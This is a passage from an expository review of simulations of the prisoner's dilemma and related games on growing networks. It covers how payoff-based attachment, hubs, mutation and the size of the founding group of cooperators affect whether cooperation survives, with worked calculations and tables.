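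Model A greatly lowers the critical ratio. At m = 32 it is about 1.3, compared with about 2.9 under ordinary preferential attachment. At b = 1.3 and c = 1, a cooperator with 64 cooperating neighbours and one defecting newcomer earns 18.2. A newcomer with 32 links to cooperators earns 41.6, more than twice as much, so its neighbours are likely to copy it. A newcomer with one link to a cooperator earns 1.3. Under proportional imitation, the cooperator never copies this newcomer, and the newcomer copies the cooperator with probability 0.11 per round, so it switches after about nine rounds on average.

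The threshold also falls as m rises, towards 1, the lowest value possible in a donation game. This happens because the newcomer's income stays at b however large m is, while the average cooperator's income keeps growing. The average cooperator now earns more than the newcomer when r > (2m + 1)/(2m − 1), which gives a threshold of 1.67 for m = 2, 1.29 for m = 4 and 1.03 for m = 32. The rough argument again gives the right trend but too low a value, as the simulated threshold at m = 32 is 1.3.

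Unlike random attachment, Model A has hubs and its newcomers bring only one link. Gomez Portillo separated these two differences in his 2013 paper by adding a growth rule with one-link newcomers but no large hubs.

| Growth rule | Links the newcomer brings | Other links added with each newcomer | Degree distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attachment | m, to random players | None | Exponential |
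| Preferential attachment | m, mostly to well-linked players | None | Power law |
| Model A | 1, most likely to a well-linked player | m − 1, each between a random player and one chosen by preferential attachment | Power law |
| Random counterpart of Model A | 1, to a random player | m − 1, each between two random players | Exponential |

He started each simulation with 1,000 cooperators, let the population grow to 10,000, and compared the last three rules at m = 4. Players used the 2013 paper's copying rule. A player considers switching only if its neighbours who use the other strategy earn more on average than the group made up of itself and the neighbours who share its strategy. It then switches with a probability that rises with the difference between the two groups' total payoffs.

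Model A had the lowest threshold, and preferential attachment had the highest. Model A's random counterpart fell in between, although its degrees are far less unequal than those under preferential attachment. Newcomers arriving with a single link therefore helped cooperators more than large hubs did. Hubs still helped, since Model A had a lower threshold than its random counterpart, but much less than they do on static networks.

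In Model A the share of cooperators also rises slightly at thresholds above r_c. In the 2013 simulations, these were r = 2 and r = 3 for m = 2, and only r = 2 for m = 3. Gomez Portillo explains them with the condition r > (k + 1)/(k − 1) from *Building Cooperative Networks*, under which a cooperator earns more than a defector linked only to it. Each time r passes one of these thresholds, another group of defectors on the edge of the network becomes likely to switch to cooperating. The increases shrink as m rises, because fewer defectors are then linked to a cooperator with so few links.

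Static networks gain nothing from Model A's way of adding links. Model A helps cooperation because a defector joins with a single link, earns little, and compares itself with a cooperator who earns much more. If Model A builds the whole network before play begins, and half the players then start as defectors in random positions, many of those defectors already have dozens of links. Even with the 2013 copying rule, Gomez Portillo found that cooperation required a far higher ratio in static networks than in growing ones, especially when m was large.

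### Defectors who appear inside the network

In both 2012 papers, defectors enter only as newcomers at the edge of the network. No player changes strategy spontaneously, whether by mistake, experiment or mutation. This assumption protects the hubs, whose cooperation is the main reason the thresholds are so low. Recovery from a defecting hub requires a very high ratio, so Gomez Portillo expects a population from his earlier models to survive only until a few well-linked players defect on their own. This happens sooner in larger populations and at higher mutation rates.

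Gomez Portillo (2014) proposes the new copying rule as a remedy in *Cooperative networks overcoming defectors by social influence*, the journal version of the 2013 paper. When a hub defects, its income rises at first, and under pairwise copying most of its neighbours would soon follow it. Under the new rule, a well-linked neighbour also considers the total income of its many cooperating neighbours, so it tends to keep cooperating, while the poorly linked neighbours switch to defection. The hub's neighbours are then poor defectors and rich cooperators, and the hub tends to return to cooperation.

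Gomez Portillo tested this on networks of 10,000 players, all cooperating at first, with no newcomers. He ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds, then measured cooperation over the next 1,000. When every player had a 1 per cent chance of mutating in each round, cooperation lasted at a low ratio. In one run with r = 2 and m = 4, the share of cooperators fluctuated around 0.96, with brief invasions that spread mainly among players with few links. Cooperation also survived at a mutation rate of 5 per cent, though the critical ratio was higher. At some higher mutation rates, cooperation did not survive at any ratio. A run with both newcomers and mutants gave almost the same result as one with mutants alone.

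Two results differ from those without mutation. First, the critical ratio is lowest at an intermediate average degree, instead of falling steadily as the number of links rises. Invasions also go deeper in networks with more links. Second, cooperation does not last forever. Defection can take over at any ratio if many hubs happen to mutate in the same round, which is very unlikely in any given round but bound to happen eventually. Gomez Portillo therefore describes his cooperative populations as having a life expectancy, which increases with r.

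### How far the evidence goes

In his 2013 paper, Gomez Portillo calls growth a "universal mechanism" for the evolution of cooperation among imitators, provided there is no mutation. He bases this on the range of growth rules, selection intensities and copying rules he tried. He also says he reached equivalent conclusions for other common games, including the stag hunt, in which a player benefits from cooperating only if the other player also cooperates. In his first paper, though, he warned that the results may not hold for every copying rule.

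The simulations show only that a population of cooperators whose hubs have already formed can absorb an unlimited number of defectors at a low and nearly constant ratio, as long as the defectors join at the edge of the network and not too quickly. Every run depends on accumulated payoffs, which let a hub's income grow without limit. No theorem confirms the thresholds, and most of them come from a single author's averages over 100 runs per setting.

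Other groups' work overlaps only partly with his. Miller and Knowles also grew networks with an attachment rule that ignores payoffs, but they used the weak prisoner's dilemma, and in one version of their model the least successful players leave. They tested networks founded by cooperators and by defectors. When the founders were defectors and T was below 1.3, random attachment led to more cooperation than payoff-based attachment, because newcomers who seek out high earners link to the founding defectors. Poncela and colleagues also found high levels of cooperation in growing networks, but their newcomers preferred to link to successful players and could be cooperators.

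## What changes when newcomers choose the most successful players?

In Gomez Portillo's model, newcomers ignore payoffs when they choose their neighbours. Under payoff-based attachment, they prefer players who earned a lot in the last round. A player's strategy then affects its income, which affects how many links it gains, and those links affect both its next income and who copies it. Most simulations show more cooperation under this rule than under random attachment, although the rule seems likely to help defectors, since a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours.

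### Two early models

*Interplay between evolutionary game and network structure* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2006) tied the network's growth to payoffs. It used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift and each can shovel or wait. If both shovel, each earns 1, and if neither does, each earns 0. If only one shovels, that driver earns 1 − q and the other earns 1 + q, where q lies between 0 and 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver does better to wait if the other shovels, but here a driver does better to shovel if the other waits, since 1 − q is more than 0. Cooperators therefore survive even when everyone meets everyone, and their share settles at 1 − q.

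One newcomer arrives after each round of copying and brings three links. A player's chance of receiving a link is proportional to P + W, where P is its payoff and W is a constant that gives players with low payoffs some chance. If a fraction x of the players cooperate and they occupy random positions, a player with k links earns k·x(2 − x) on average, whatever q is. Payoff is then proportional to degree, so with W = 0 the rule amounts to ordinary preferential attachment, and Ren and colleagues derive a power-law degree distribution with an exponent of 3. A larger W makes the power law steeper and the hubs smaller.

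In their simulations, the share of cooperators rose sharply while the network grew to about 500 players and its hubs formed. The share then settled above the level reached when everyone meets everyone, though a larger W lowered it. Perc and Szolnoki call the work pioneering, although no journal published it. The simulations used the snowdrift game, which favors cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does, so the prisoner's dilemma remained an open question.

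*Network Growth via Preferential Attachment based on Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Toyota, 2007) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn g each, two defectors lose g each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gains 5 while the cooperator loses 5. Each player also plays against itself and copies its best-earning neighbour. One newcomer joins per round with five links. In the simulations, defectors always took the lead early. They kept it when g was below 4, cooperators eventually drove them out when g was above 4.4, and either strategy could win when g was in between.

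The switch happens near the value of g at which a single cooperator can convert defectors. A cooperator who joins a population of defectors earns g − 25. Each defector it links to already had at least five neighbours, so the defector earns at most 5 − 6g. If g is above 30/7, or about 4.29, the newcomer earns more than any of its neighbours, and they copy it.

Toyota's networks had no large hubs. A player's chance of receiving a link depends on 1/(1 + e^(−P/30)), where P is the player's payoff. This value is one half at zero payoff and never exceeds 1, so the most successful player is at most twice as attractive as one who earned nothing. Degrees fell off exponentially when everyone cooperated. They fell off even more abruptly when everyone defected, because each extra link then reduced its owner's payoff by g and made the owner less attractive. Payoff-based attachment produces hubs only if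 the formula makes high earners sufficiently more attractive than other players.

### Evolutionary preferential attachment

The best-known version is the 2008 model of Poncela and colleagues, who named the rule evolutionary preferential attachment. Players play the weak prisoner's dilemma and use proportional imitation. The network starts with three cooperators, all linked to one another. Each newcomer brings two links and cooperates or defects with equal probability. A player i who earned P_i in the last round receives a given link with probability

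(1 − ε + ε·P_i) / Σ_j (1 − ε + ε·P_j),

where the sum runs over all players in the network. The weight ε lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much payoffs matter. The table shows how many times as likely a player is to receive a link as a player who earned nothing.

| Weight ε | Player who earned 2 | Player who earned 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 451 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 4,951 |

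Ten newcomers join between two rounds of copying and choose whom to link to based on payoffs from the last round. When ε is close to 1, a newcomer therefore attracts almost no links until it has played. Payoffs start again from zero every round. The network stops growing at 1,000 players, so players copy one another only about a hundred times while it forms. Poncela and colleagues averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting.

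Adding one, five or twenty newcomers per round gave the same kind of result as adding ten, and so did having players always copy their best neighbour. But when players copied more than once between arrivals, each run ended with everyone using the same strategy instead of a mix of cooperators and defectors. Poncela and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic.

When ε is near 0, newcomers choose almost at random, and the share of players with a given degree falls exponentially as degree increases. The network is scale-free when ε is near 1. For any temptation above 1, cooperation rises with ε and is highest near ε = 1.

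This is surprising because defectors do better in every single game, so they might be expected to attract the newcomers who care most about success. But a defector earns only from cooperators, so new links make it more successful only if the new partners cooperate. If everyone defected, everyone would earn 0 and have the same weight, 1 − ε. Newcomers would then choose at random, even at ε = 0.99, and no new hubs would form.

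Hubs can therefore form under this rule only while some players cooperate, so the scale-free networks in the simulations indicate that cooperators survived. The unequal degrees in turn help the cooperators, as they do on static networks. Near ε = 1, however, degrees were most unequal at the highest temptations, even though cooperation was not highest there.

Miller and Knowles (2015), in *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, simulated the same model, also with ten newcomers per round. At T = 2.2, defectors took over completely in some runs, while cooperators survived in others. The outcomes did not converge even in longer runs of up to 200,000 rounds. A moderate average share of cooperators at a high temptation therefore may not describe a typical network. The results also depend on the founders being cooperators.

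### Cooperators in the middle, defectors at the top

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that permanent cooperators occupy the hubs of static scale-free networks. But when the growing network reached 1,000 players at ε = 0.99, cooperators were most common among players with a moderate number of links. They were rarer among players with few links, and the hubs were less likely to cooperate the higher the temptation to defect was.

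Poncela and colleagues explain this by separating two flows that change a player's number of cooperating neighbours. One is the arrival of newcomers, and the other is copying among the neighbours it already has. Over one round of copying, a player who earns P_i gains on average

½ · m · n · P_i / Σ_j P_j

cooperating neighbours from arrivals, where n is the number of newcomers per round and the factor ½ reflects that half of them cooperate. With the same number of cooperating neighbours, a defector earns T times as much as a cooperator, so newcomers reach it T times as fast.

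Suppose T = 2, payoffs across the network total 1,000, and ten newcomers add 20 links per round. A cooperating hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 50, or 5 per cent of the total, so it gains about one link per round. A defecting hub with the same neighbours earns 100 and gains about two. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 and gains about one link every twelve rounds, and the network stops growing after 100 rounds.

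New arrivals therefore affect the hubs more than copying does, and hubs that defect gain links faster than hubs that cooperate. Players in the middle receive newcomers so rarely that their neighbourhoods stay the same for long stretches. Copying then has time to settle as it would on a static network, where players with a middling number of links mostly cooperate. An occasional newcomer may set off a burst of switching before the neighbourhood settles again. The players with the fewest links are mostly recent arrivals, half of whom began as defectors, and others who have copied a defecting hub.

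The argument about hubs leaves out what a defecting hub loses. Its cooperating neighbours tend to copy it, and those that do stop adding to its payoff. A newcomer with two links compares itself with the hub in every second round on average, and copies it with a probability roughly equal to the share of the hub's neighbours who cooperate. By this rough estimate, a defecting hub with 50 links that attracts 30 per cent of all new links gains three cooperating neighbours per round, which is enough to maintain about 17 at a time. If its share of new links falls to 3 per cent, it can maintain only five or six. The calculation ignores neighbours who return to cooperation by copying someone else, but it indicates why a defecting hub does best early on, when it has few rivals for newcomers. Poncela and colleagues likewise describe defecting hubs that thrive for a time, fall into the middle ranks as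 the network grows, and become cooperators there.

A defector earns T times as much as a cooperator only if both have the same number of cooperating neighbours, and two players of the same degree may not. In *Growing networks driven by the Evolutionary Prisoners's Dilemma game*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues examined one run at T = 1.8 in which cooperators and defectors of the same degree earned nearly the same by the end of growth. A defecting hub must then have had only a little over half as many cooperating neighbours as a cooperating hub of its size, since it earned 1.8 times as much from each. The two hubs would have attracted newcomers at about the same rate, so by that point defection no longer gave a hub an advantage in growth.

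Poncela and colleagues report that the cooperators linked to defecting hubs mostly had few links themselves, while cooperating hubs linked to one another as well as to many poorly linked players. A defecting hub therefore gets its payoff from players who are likely to copy it, while cooperating hubs also support each other. This arrangement can persist after the network stops growing, although cooperators then take over more of the network unless the temptation to defect is very high.

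### How cooperating triangles grow

Links between cooperators build up because each newcomer brings two links at once. A newcomer who favours high earners may link to a rich defecting hub, which it sooner or later copies. If its other neighbours defect too, the newcomer then earns nothing and attracts no links of its own.

Alternatively, the newcomer may link to two neighbouring members of a cooperating cluster, forming a triangle. If the newcomer cooperates, both earn more. For example, if each already has four cooperating neighbours, its income rises from 4 to 5, so at ε near 1 it becomes about 25 per cent more likely to receive the next link. If the newcomer defects, it may convert its two neighbours, but then all three lose income and the group stops attracting links. Poncela and colleagues conclude that defectors therefore cannot exploit such a cluster for long.

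This process leaves a measurable trace. The clustering coefficient of a player is the fraction of all pairs among its neighbours that are themselves linked. A player with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 such pairs. Suppose that every newcomer closes a triangle. A new player starts with two links and one triangle, and each later newcomer that links to it adds one link and one triangle. A player with k links therefore belongs to k − 1 triangles, and its clustering coefficient is

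(k − 1) / (k(k − 1)/2) = 2/k.

A player with two links has a clustering coefficient of 1, one with ten links has 0.2, and a hub with a hundred links has 0.02. In the simulations near ε = 1, clustering did fall roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of links, as it does in many real networks.

The match supports the idea that newcomers often link to pairs of neighbours, but it does not show that they always do. If they did, the network's average clustering would settle at a constant value as it grew, because the shares of players with each degree also settle. Poncela and colleagues found that average clustering stayed constant only when the temptation T was at least 2.5 and kept falling at lower values, so some newcomers there must have linked to two players who were not neighbours. The members of a triangle also need not be cooperators, because newcomers who link to two neighbouring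 hubs form triangles whatever strategies the hubs use.

### When newcomers all choose the same few players

In their 2009 model, Poncela and colleagues replaced the linear formula with an exponential one. A newcomer links to player j with probability

e^(α·P_j) / Σ_i e^(α·P_i),

where α sets how strongly payoffs attract newcomers. At α = 0 newcomers choose at random. Players play the donation game and copy by the Fermi rule. The network again grows from three cooperators to 1,000 players, with two links per newcomer and usually ten newcomers per round.

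Two players' relative chances of receiving a link depend on the difference between their payoffs under the exponential formula, and mainly on the ratio under the linear one. If the players earned 50 and 60 and ε is near 1, the linear formula makes the richer one 1.2 times as likely to receive a link. The exponential formula makes that player 2.7 times as likely at α = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 1. As with the selection intensity in the Fermi rule, a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

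To isolate the formula's effect on the network, Poncela and colleagues first let every game pay 1, so that a player's payoff equals its degree. For small α, the chance of receiving a link is proportional to the degree plus a constant, 1/α, as in ordinary preferential attachment. At α = 0.1, some players already had far more links than a power law would predict. At α = 1, over 99.9 per cent of the players in a network of 10,000 had only two links, and two of the three founders were linked to almost everyone else. Chance decides which two, because a founder that happens to receive three more links than another is 20 times as likely to receive the next, so an early lead soon becomes permanent.

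The donation game changed these networks only slightly. Stronger selection produced more players with few links and fewer with many. Attachment had a much larger effect on cooperation. Under random attachment, cooperation did not take hold, though a few cooperators survived at high benefit-to-cost ratios. Gomez Portillo found lasting cooperation under random attachment even when all newcomers defected, but his populations began with thousands of cooperators instead of three.

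Payoff-based attachment raised cooperation substantially, especially when many newcomers arrived between rounds of copying. That seems to contradict Gomez Portillo, who found that fast growth helps defectors. A calculation in the 2009 paper shows where the difference comes from. If n newcomers arrive before the first copying and all link to the three founders, each founder gains 2n/3 links on average, half of them from cooperators. A founder then earns b(2 + n/3) − c(2 + 2n/3), and a defecting newcomer earns 2b. The founder earns more if

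r > 2 + 6/n.

With two newcomers the ratio must exceed 5, with ten 2.6, and with very many only 2. If every newcomer defected, as in Gomez Portillo's models, each new link would lower a founder's payoff by c, so the founders would fall behind at any ratio. Fast growth therefore helps the founders when enough newcomers cooperate and hurts them when none do. Poncela and colleagues point out that the formula is accurate only at the very start of growth. In the weak game, which is again much easier for cooperators, the same comparison gives T < 1 + n/6, or about 2.67 for ten newcomers.

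Cooperation also depended on how strongly newcomers favoured high earners. Poncela and colleagues continued the game for 10,000 rounds after the network stopped growing. At α = 0.1, cooperators then made up more than half the population only at very high ratios, but at α = 1 they made up nearly all of it when the ratio was large. Stronger selection reduced cooperation at low ratios and increased it at high ones, and for α = 1 the effect reversed at a ratio of about 3.5. At α = 1, cooperation could reach high levels even when β = 0, where players copy one another regardless of payoff, so newcomers' choice of partners can favour cooperators on its own.

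A network with two or three very large hubs is also fragile. The strategies of the players around those hubs determine what happens to everyone else, so chance events early in growth matter far more than on an ordinary scale-free network.

The four growth models differ mainly in how steeply a player's attractiveness rises with its payoff P.

| Model | Game | Weight of a player who earned P | Copying rule | Network when payoffs matter most |
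|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Snowdrift | P + W | Fermi rule | Scale-free |
| Toyota | Prisoner's dilemma with costly mutual defection | 1/(1 + e^(−P/30)) | Copy the best neighbour | No large hubs |
| Poncela and colleagues, 2008 | Weak prisoner's dilemma | 1 − ε + εP | Proportional imitation | Scale-free |
| Poncela and colleagues, 2009 | Donation game | e^(αP) | Fermi rule | Two hubs linked to almost everyone |

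### Hubs that can lose their links

In all four models links are permanent, so a hub may change its strategy or lose income but never loses links. Sakiyama and Takahara (2025), in *Emergence of a complex network structure on a Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studied a population in which payoffs influence which links form and which break. The population stays at 1,000 players, who play the weak prisoner's dilemma. They start on a random network with an average of five links each, and half cooperate and half defect at the start.

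Only a player who earns the least in its neighbourhood changes its links. With probability p, it picks a random neighbour, looks at that neighbour and the neighbour's neighbours, and links to the highest earner among them if the two are not already linked. With probability 1 − p, it cuts its link to the highest earner among its neighbours. A high earner can therefore gain links from low earners two steps away and lose links to low earners next to it.

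The average degree rose abruptly when p passed a critical value of about 0.75. Near that value, the degrees followed an approximate power law, with visible humps. This scale-free pattern is less robust than the one in the 2008 growth model, because Sakiyama and Takahara adjusted p separately for each temptation to obtain it, from 0.75 at T = 1.9 to 0.80 at T = 1.5, and fitted each power law to a single run. The network always had hubs, but they were not always the same players. In one run, one player became a hub and stayed one, while another gained many links and later lost many of them.

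Some features resembled those of the growing networks. Both cooperators and defectors became hubs, but defectors did so more often, probably because their high payoffs attracted links. Hubs also tended not to link to one another. Cooperators and defectors coexisted at T = 1.9 for the full 100,000 rounds.

The coexistence depended on an unusual rule for changing strategy. A player who earns the most in its neighbourhood keeps its strategy, even if others tie with it. Any other player counts the cooperators among itself and its neighbours over the last two rounds, then defects with a probability equal to their share. If eight of ten had cooperated, it would defect with probability 0.8. Such players tend to adopt whichever strategy was rarer around them rather than the most successful one, which almost guarantees that both strategies survive. When Sakiyama and Takahara let everyone copy the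 best-earning neighbour instead, with the same rule for links at p = 0.75, about 99 per cent of the players ended up defecting.

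## How many cooperators must there be at the start?

Gomez Portillo began his first simulations with 5,000 cooperators so that the network had hubs before any defector arrived. A young network has no hubs, and its members have about as many links as a newcomer brings, so a newcomer who defects can earn more than any of them.

Rearranging the earlier condition for m links, a cooperator earns more than such a newcomer only if

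k > (mr + 1)/(r − 1),

which means more than six cooperating neighbours when m = 4 and r = 3.5. The table shows how soon a network provides them if it grows from four founders who are all linked to one another.

| Players in the network | Average number of links | Share of the population a newcomer links to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 7 | 20% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 4% |

In a group of eight, only a player linked to everyone else has the seven cooperating neighbours it needs, and the newcomer reaches half the group at once. In a group of a hundred, the neighbours that the newcomer converts to defection are surrounded by others who keep cooperating.

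### The cooperative seed

To find how many initial cooperators are needed for cooperation to survive reliably, Gomez Portillo starts with N_i cooperators and adds only defectors until the population reaches 10,000. He repeats this 500 times and counts a run as successful if more than half the players cooperate at the end. The share of successful runs rises steeply with N_i and reaches 1 at a fairly small size. He calls a group of that size a cooperative seed.

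A success rate of 1 means none of the 500 runs failed. A group with a true failure rate of 1 in 500 would still have no failures in 500 runs about 37 per cent of the time, so failure beyond the seed size is rare but not necessarily impossible.

When the benefit-to-cost ratio r was just above its critical value, the seed was larger when selection was weaker and when newcomers brought more links (a higher m). The effect of m follows from the condition above. At r = 3.5, a cooperator needs at least four cooperating neighbours if m = 2 and at least twelve if m = 8, and twelve is impossible in a group of ten. An earlier version of the paper measured the seed with newcomers who cooperated half the time instead of never, and Gomez Portillo reports that his conclusions did not depend on this choice.

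*Building Cooperative Networks* compares three ways of joining at r = 3.5.

| How newcomers join | Approximate size of the seed | Cooperating neighbours needed to earn more than a defecting newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| m links at once, by preferential attachment | 100 | More than 1.4m + 0.4 |
| One link (Model A) | 20 | 2 |
| One link at a time, with copying in between | The founding group | 2 |

A smaller seed is enough in Model A, where the other new links join existing players, because the newcomer earns b instead of mb. A cooperator then needs only two cooperating neighbours to earn more than the newcomer, which is possible even in a very small group. The ratio of 3.5 is also further above the critical ratio in Model A than under preferential attachment, which probably explains part of the difference.

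The seed in Model A is still larger than the few players this comparison suggests. One likely reason is that some of the other m − 1 links reach defectors who have not switched yet. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 7, so a cooperator linked to it needs four other cooperating neighbours to earn more.

If players can copy one another between the arrival of single links, a newcomer has often become a cooperator by the time it receives its second link. In a founding group of m cooperators who are all linked to one another, each has m − 1 cooperating neighbours, so when m is at least 3 the founders can withstand such a newcomer at r = 3.5 without the network growing first.

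### Building up from two players

Gomez Portillo also follows a population from its first two members and finds that he must assume three initial cooperators. Two are not enough because they form a short chain, and a defector who joins at its end takes over the chain at any value of r.

If the third player cooperates and the three form a triangle, each earns 5 when b = 3.5 and c = 1. A fourth player who joins with one link and defects earns 3.5, while its neighbour earns 4. Under proportional imitation, the neighbour never copies the newcomer. The newcomer copies its neighbour with probability 0.5/(3 × 4.5), or about 4 per cent per round, so it takes about 27 rounds on average to start cooperating.

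The triangle survives only if it has that much time. If a second defector links to the same cooperator before the first has switched, the cooperator's payoff drops to 3 and it may start to defect. If the population grows by 0.1 per cent per round, about 220 rounds pass between the arrivals of the fourth and fifth players, which is usually enough, but only about 22 pass if it grows by 1 per cent.

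After the fourth player switches to cooperation, it remains vulnerable because it has only one cooperating neighbour. A fifth player who defects and links to it can turn it back into a defector, but defection does not spread into the triangle. A second link to the triangle, formed after the fourth player starts cooperating, would remove this vulnerability.

### Where the first cooperators come from

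Gomez Portillo's simplest explanation is that the seed of cooperators forms by chance. If each early player cooperates with probability P_c, the first N players all cooperate with probability P_c to the power N.

| Size of the seed | Chance if P_c = 0.5 | Chance if P_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 12% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 38,000 |

Chance could reasonably explain a seed of three, since one small group in eight would begin that way. A seed of 20 would take about a million attempts. The table somewhat overstates the difficulty, because groups smaller than the seed also succeed in some runs. Still, Gomez Portillo concedes that chance is not a full explanation, because in many natural cases cooperation is highly probable from the earliest stages.

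His other justification, for the first three cooperators, is based on sexual reproduction, since two parents and one child already make three. He argues that a newborn is less able than its parents to survive alone, so cooperators can do better than defectors even when both have the same number of links. Newborns also cannot reproduce at first, which delays the spread of a child's defection.

The child's weakness has to be large for this to work. Suppose each player has a basic income besides its payoffs from the game, and a child's basic income is lower than a parent's by h. If the child defects against one of two cooperating parents, that parent earns b − 2c from the game and the child earns b, so the parent stays ahead only if h is more than 2c. If the child defects against both parents, h must exceed b + 2c. With b = 3.5 and c = 1, h must exceed 5.5, which is more than twice what each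 parent earned from the other before the child arrived.

The argument also relies on family ties, which can explain cooperation without any network. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if the relatedness exceeds c/b. A parent and child have a relatedness of one half, so at r = 3.5 selection already favours help between them. The parents are usually unrelated, so their cooperation needs a separate explanation, such as a shared interest in the child. Reproduction is therefore a plausible source of the first three cooperators in a family or an insect colony, but not in a group that begins with strangers.

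### Seeds that must also survive mutation

These seeds only have to withstand newcomers. Existing players who spontaneously start to defect are more dangerous to a small group. If one member of the triangle defects, it earns 7 and the other two earn 1.5 each. A defecting newcomer would earn only 3.5, because it has one link to the triangle, while the existing member has two.

In 2013, Gomez Portillo measured the seed again with mutation and his new copying rule, on Model A networks with m = 4. Mutants rather than newcomers made small populations unstable. The seed was smaller when r was higher, and larger when the mutation rate was high relative to the growth rate.

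A population of N players produces about P_m·N mutants per round, where P_m is the mutation rate, and gains about n·N newcomers, where n is the growth rate. It therefore produces about P_m/n mutants for each player it adds. If both rates are 1 per cent, a group that grows from 10 to 50 players produces about 40 mutants on the way. If the growth rate is instead 0.1 per cent, it produces about 400. Slow growth helps a population absorb defecting newcomers, but it also keeps the population small and exposed to mutants for longer.

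Gomez Portillo suggests that even fewer initial cooperators might be enough because mutation may be rarer among relatives, who would make up much of a small population that grows by reproduction. He reasons that parents who stop cooperating lower their offspring's chance of surviving. He did not simulate this.

### Number and position

The outcome also depends on where the cooperators start. *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* describes a static network in which a fixed number of cooperators, all with the same degree, start among defectors. The population always ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The cooperators died out when their degree was low and took over when it was high enough. According to the study, a good starting group needs many links to the rest of the network, but also enough members and enough links among them, and the players of highest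 degree may be too few to provide this.

On a square lattice, everyone has the same degree, but a player's position within a group of cooperators still matters. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) cites a result for the weak prisoner's dilemma in which players copy their best-earning neighbour. Defectors cannot invade a rectangular block of cooperators at least three players wide and three long, even for T between 5/3 and 8/3. In a three-by-three block, the central player has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. A defector outside touches at most three cooperators and earns at most 3T, which is less than 8 in this range. The other cooperators in the block are all next to the central player and copy it, so it protects them much as a cooperating hub protects its neighbours.

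### Founders who meet many newcomers at once

In the 2009 model by Poncela and colleagues, three cooperating founders can be enough because half the newcomers cooperate too. Their threshold for three founders, r > 2 + 6/n, is one case of a general formula. With N₀ founders and 1/τ newcomers who bring m links each, the same comparison shows that a founder and a defecting newcomer earn equal amounts when

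b/c = (1/τ + N₀(N₀ − 1)/m) / (1/(2τ) − N₀ + N₀(N₀ − 1)/m).

For N₀ = 3, m = 2 and τ = 0.1, this equals 13/5, or 2.6, as given earlier. In the next table, m stays at 2 while the numbers of founders and newcomers vary.

| Founders (N₀) | Ratio needed, one newcomer per round | Ratio needed, ten newcomers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No ratio is enough | 2.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
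| 10 | 1.30 | 1.38 |

Poncela and colleagues conclude that cooperation spreads more easily at the start when there are more founders and more newcomers per round. But extra newcomers help only small founding groups. With m = 2, they make no difference to a group of five and make cooperation harder for larger groups. Five founders already have enough cooperating neighbours to match a defector at r = 2, which is also the threshold the formula approaches as the number of newcomers becomes very large. A larger group can match a defector at a lower r without newcomers, so adding them, when half of them defect, raises the r it needs.

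In the simulations with three founders, ten newcomers per round and α = 1, the effect of selection reversed at a ratio of about 3.5, where cooperation also reached about 50 per cent. Poncela and colleagues regard the formula as evidence that such a crossover should exist, not as a prediction of where, because it covers only the first comparison, while the simulated figure comes from networks that had long finished growing.

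The formula also uses the average number of cooperating newcomers, but the actual number varies between runs. If x of the first ten newcomers cooperate, the founders earn more on average than a defecting newcomer when r > 13/x. This threshold is 2.6 for five cooperators, as before, but 3.25 for four and 4.33 for three. Even at r = 3, the founders therefore earn less on average than a defecting newcomer in the 38 per cent of runs in which four or fewer newcomers cooperate. These early chance differences can have lasting effects in a network that depends on two or three hubs.

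### When the founders defect

Miller and Knowles ran the 2008 model of payoff-based attachment with three defecting founders instead of three cooperating ones. As before, half the newcomers cooperated and nobody left the network. At T = 2.2, defectors took over in all ten runs they plotted. Miller and Knowles also paired 240 runs founded by cooperators with 240 founded by defectors at the same temptation. The final level of cooperation differed in 178 pairs, and in 151 of those it was higher with cooperating founders.

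When the founders defect, payoff-based attachment works against cooperation because only the founders earn anything at first. They earn nothing from one another, but each gets T from every cooperating newcomer that links to it. The newcomer earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects, because all its neighbours are defectors. Later newcomers therefore prefer to link to the founders, and those who cooperate raise the founders' payoffs until these cooperators start to copy the founders and defect.

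For example, if T = 1.2 and ten newcomers join, each founder gains about 6.7 links, half of them from cooperators, and earns 4. With ε = 0.99, the value Miller and Knowles used, a founder is then about 400 times as likely to receive a link as a player who earned nothing. The founders receive about 99 per cent of the next links, so cooperators have almost no chance to link to one another.

Under random attachment, each link from the second group of newcomers goes to a founder with probability 3/13, or 23 per cent, so about 58 per cent of the group link to no founder. Some of the first group are still cooperating, because each copies a founder with a probability of only about 38 per cent in the first round. When a cooperator links to one of them, both earn 1, and a cluster begins to form. The founders' share of new links then shrinks as the population grows. This would explain why Miller and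 Knowles found an advantage for random attachment at T below 1.3. When the founders cooperated, payoff-based attachment did better. These results are averages of only ten runs per setting.

Random attachment does not always produce cooperation when the founders defect. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *The Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, tested it in a game played by groups. Each player and its neighbours form a group whose members may each contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Populations that grew from three defectors by random attachment, with nobody leaving, could end up mostly defecting even when the multiplier equalled the average group size. At that multiplier, a contributor in an average-sized group gets its whole contribution back.

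Miller and Knowles compare the founders and their converts to a coral reef with a dead core. Defectors inside the core earn nothing because all their neighbors defect. Cooperators who join at the edge provide payoffs to the defectors they link to, then become defectors themselves. Low payoffs inside the core do not weaken it, because cooperators cannot reach it without passing the edge. Only removing the lowest earners reliably broke this pattern in the simulations.

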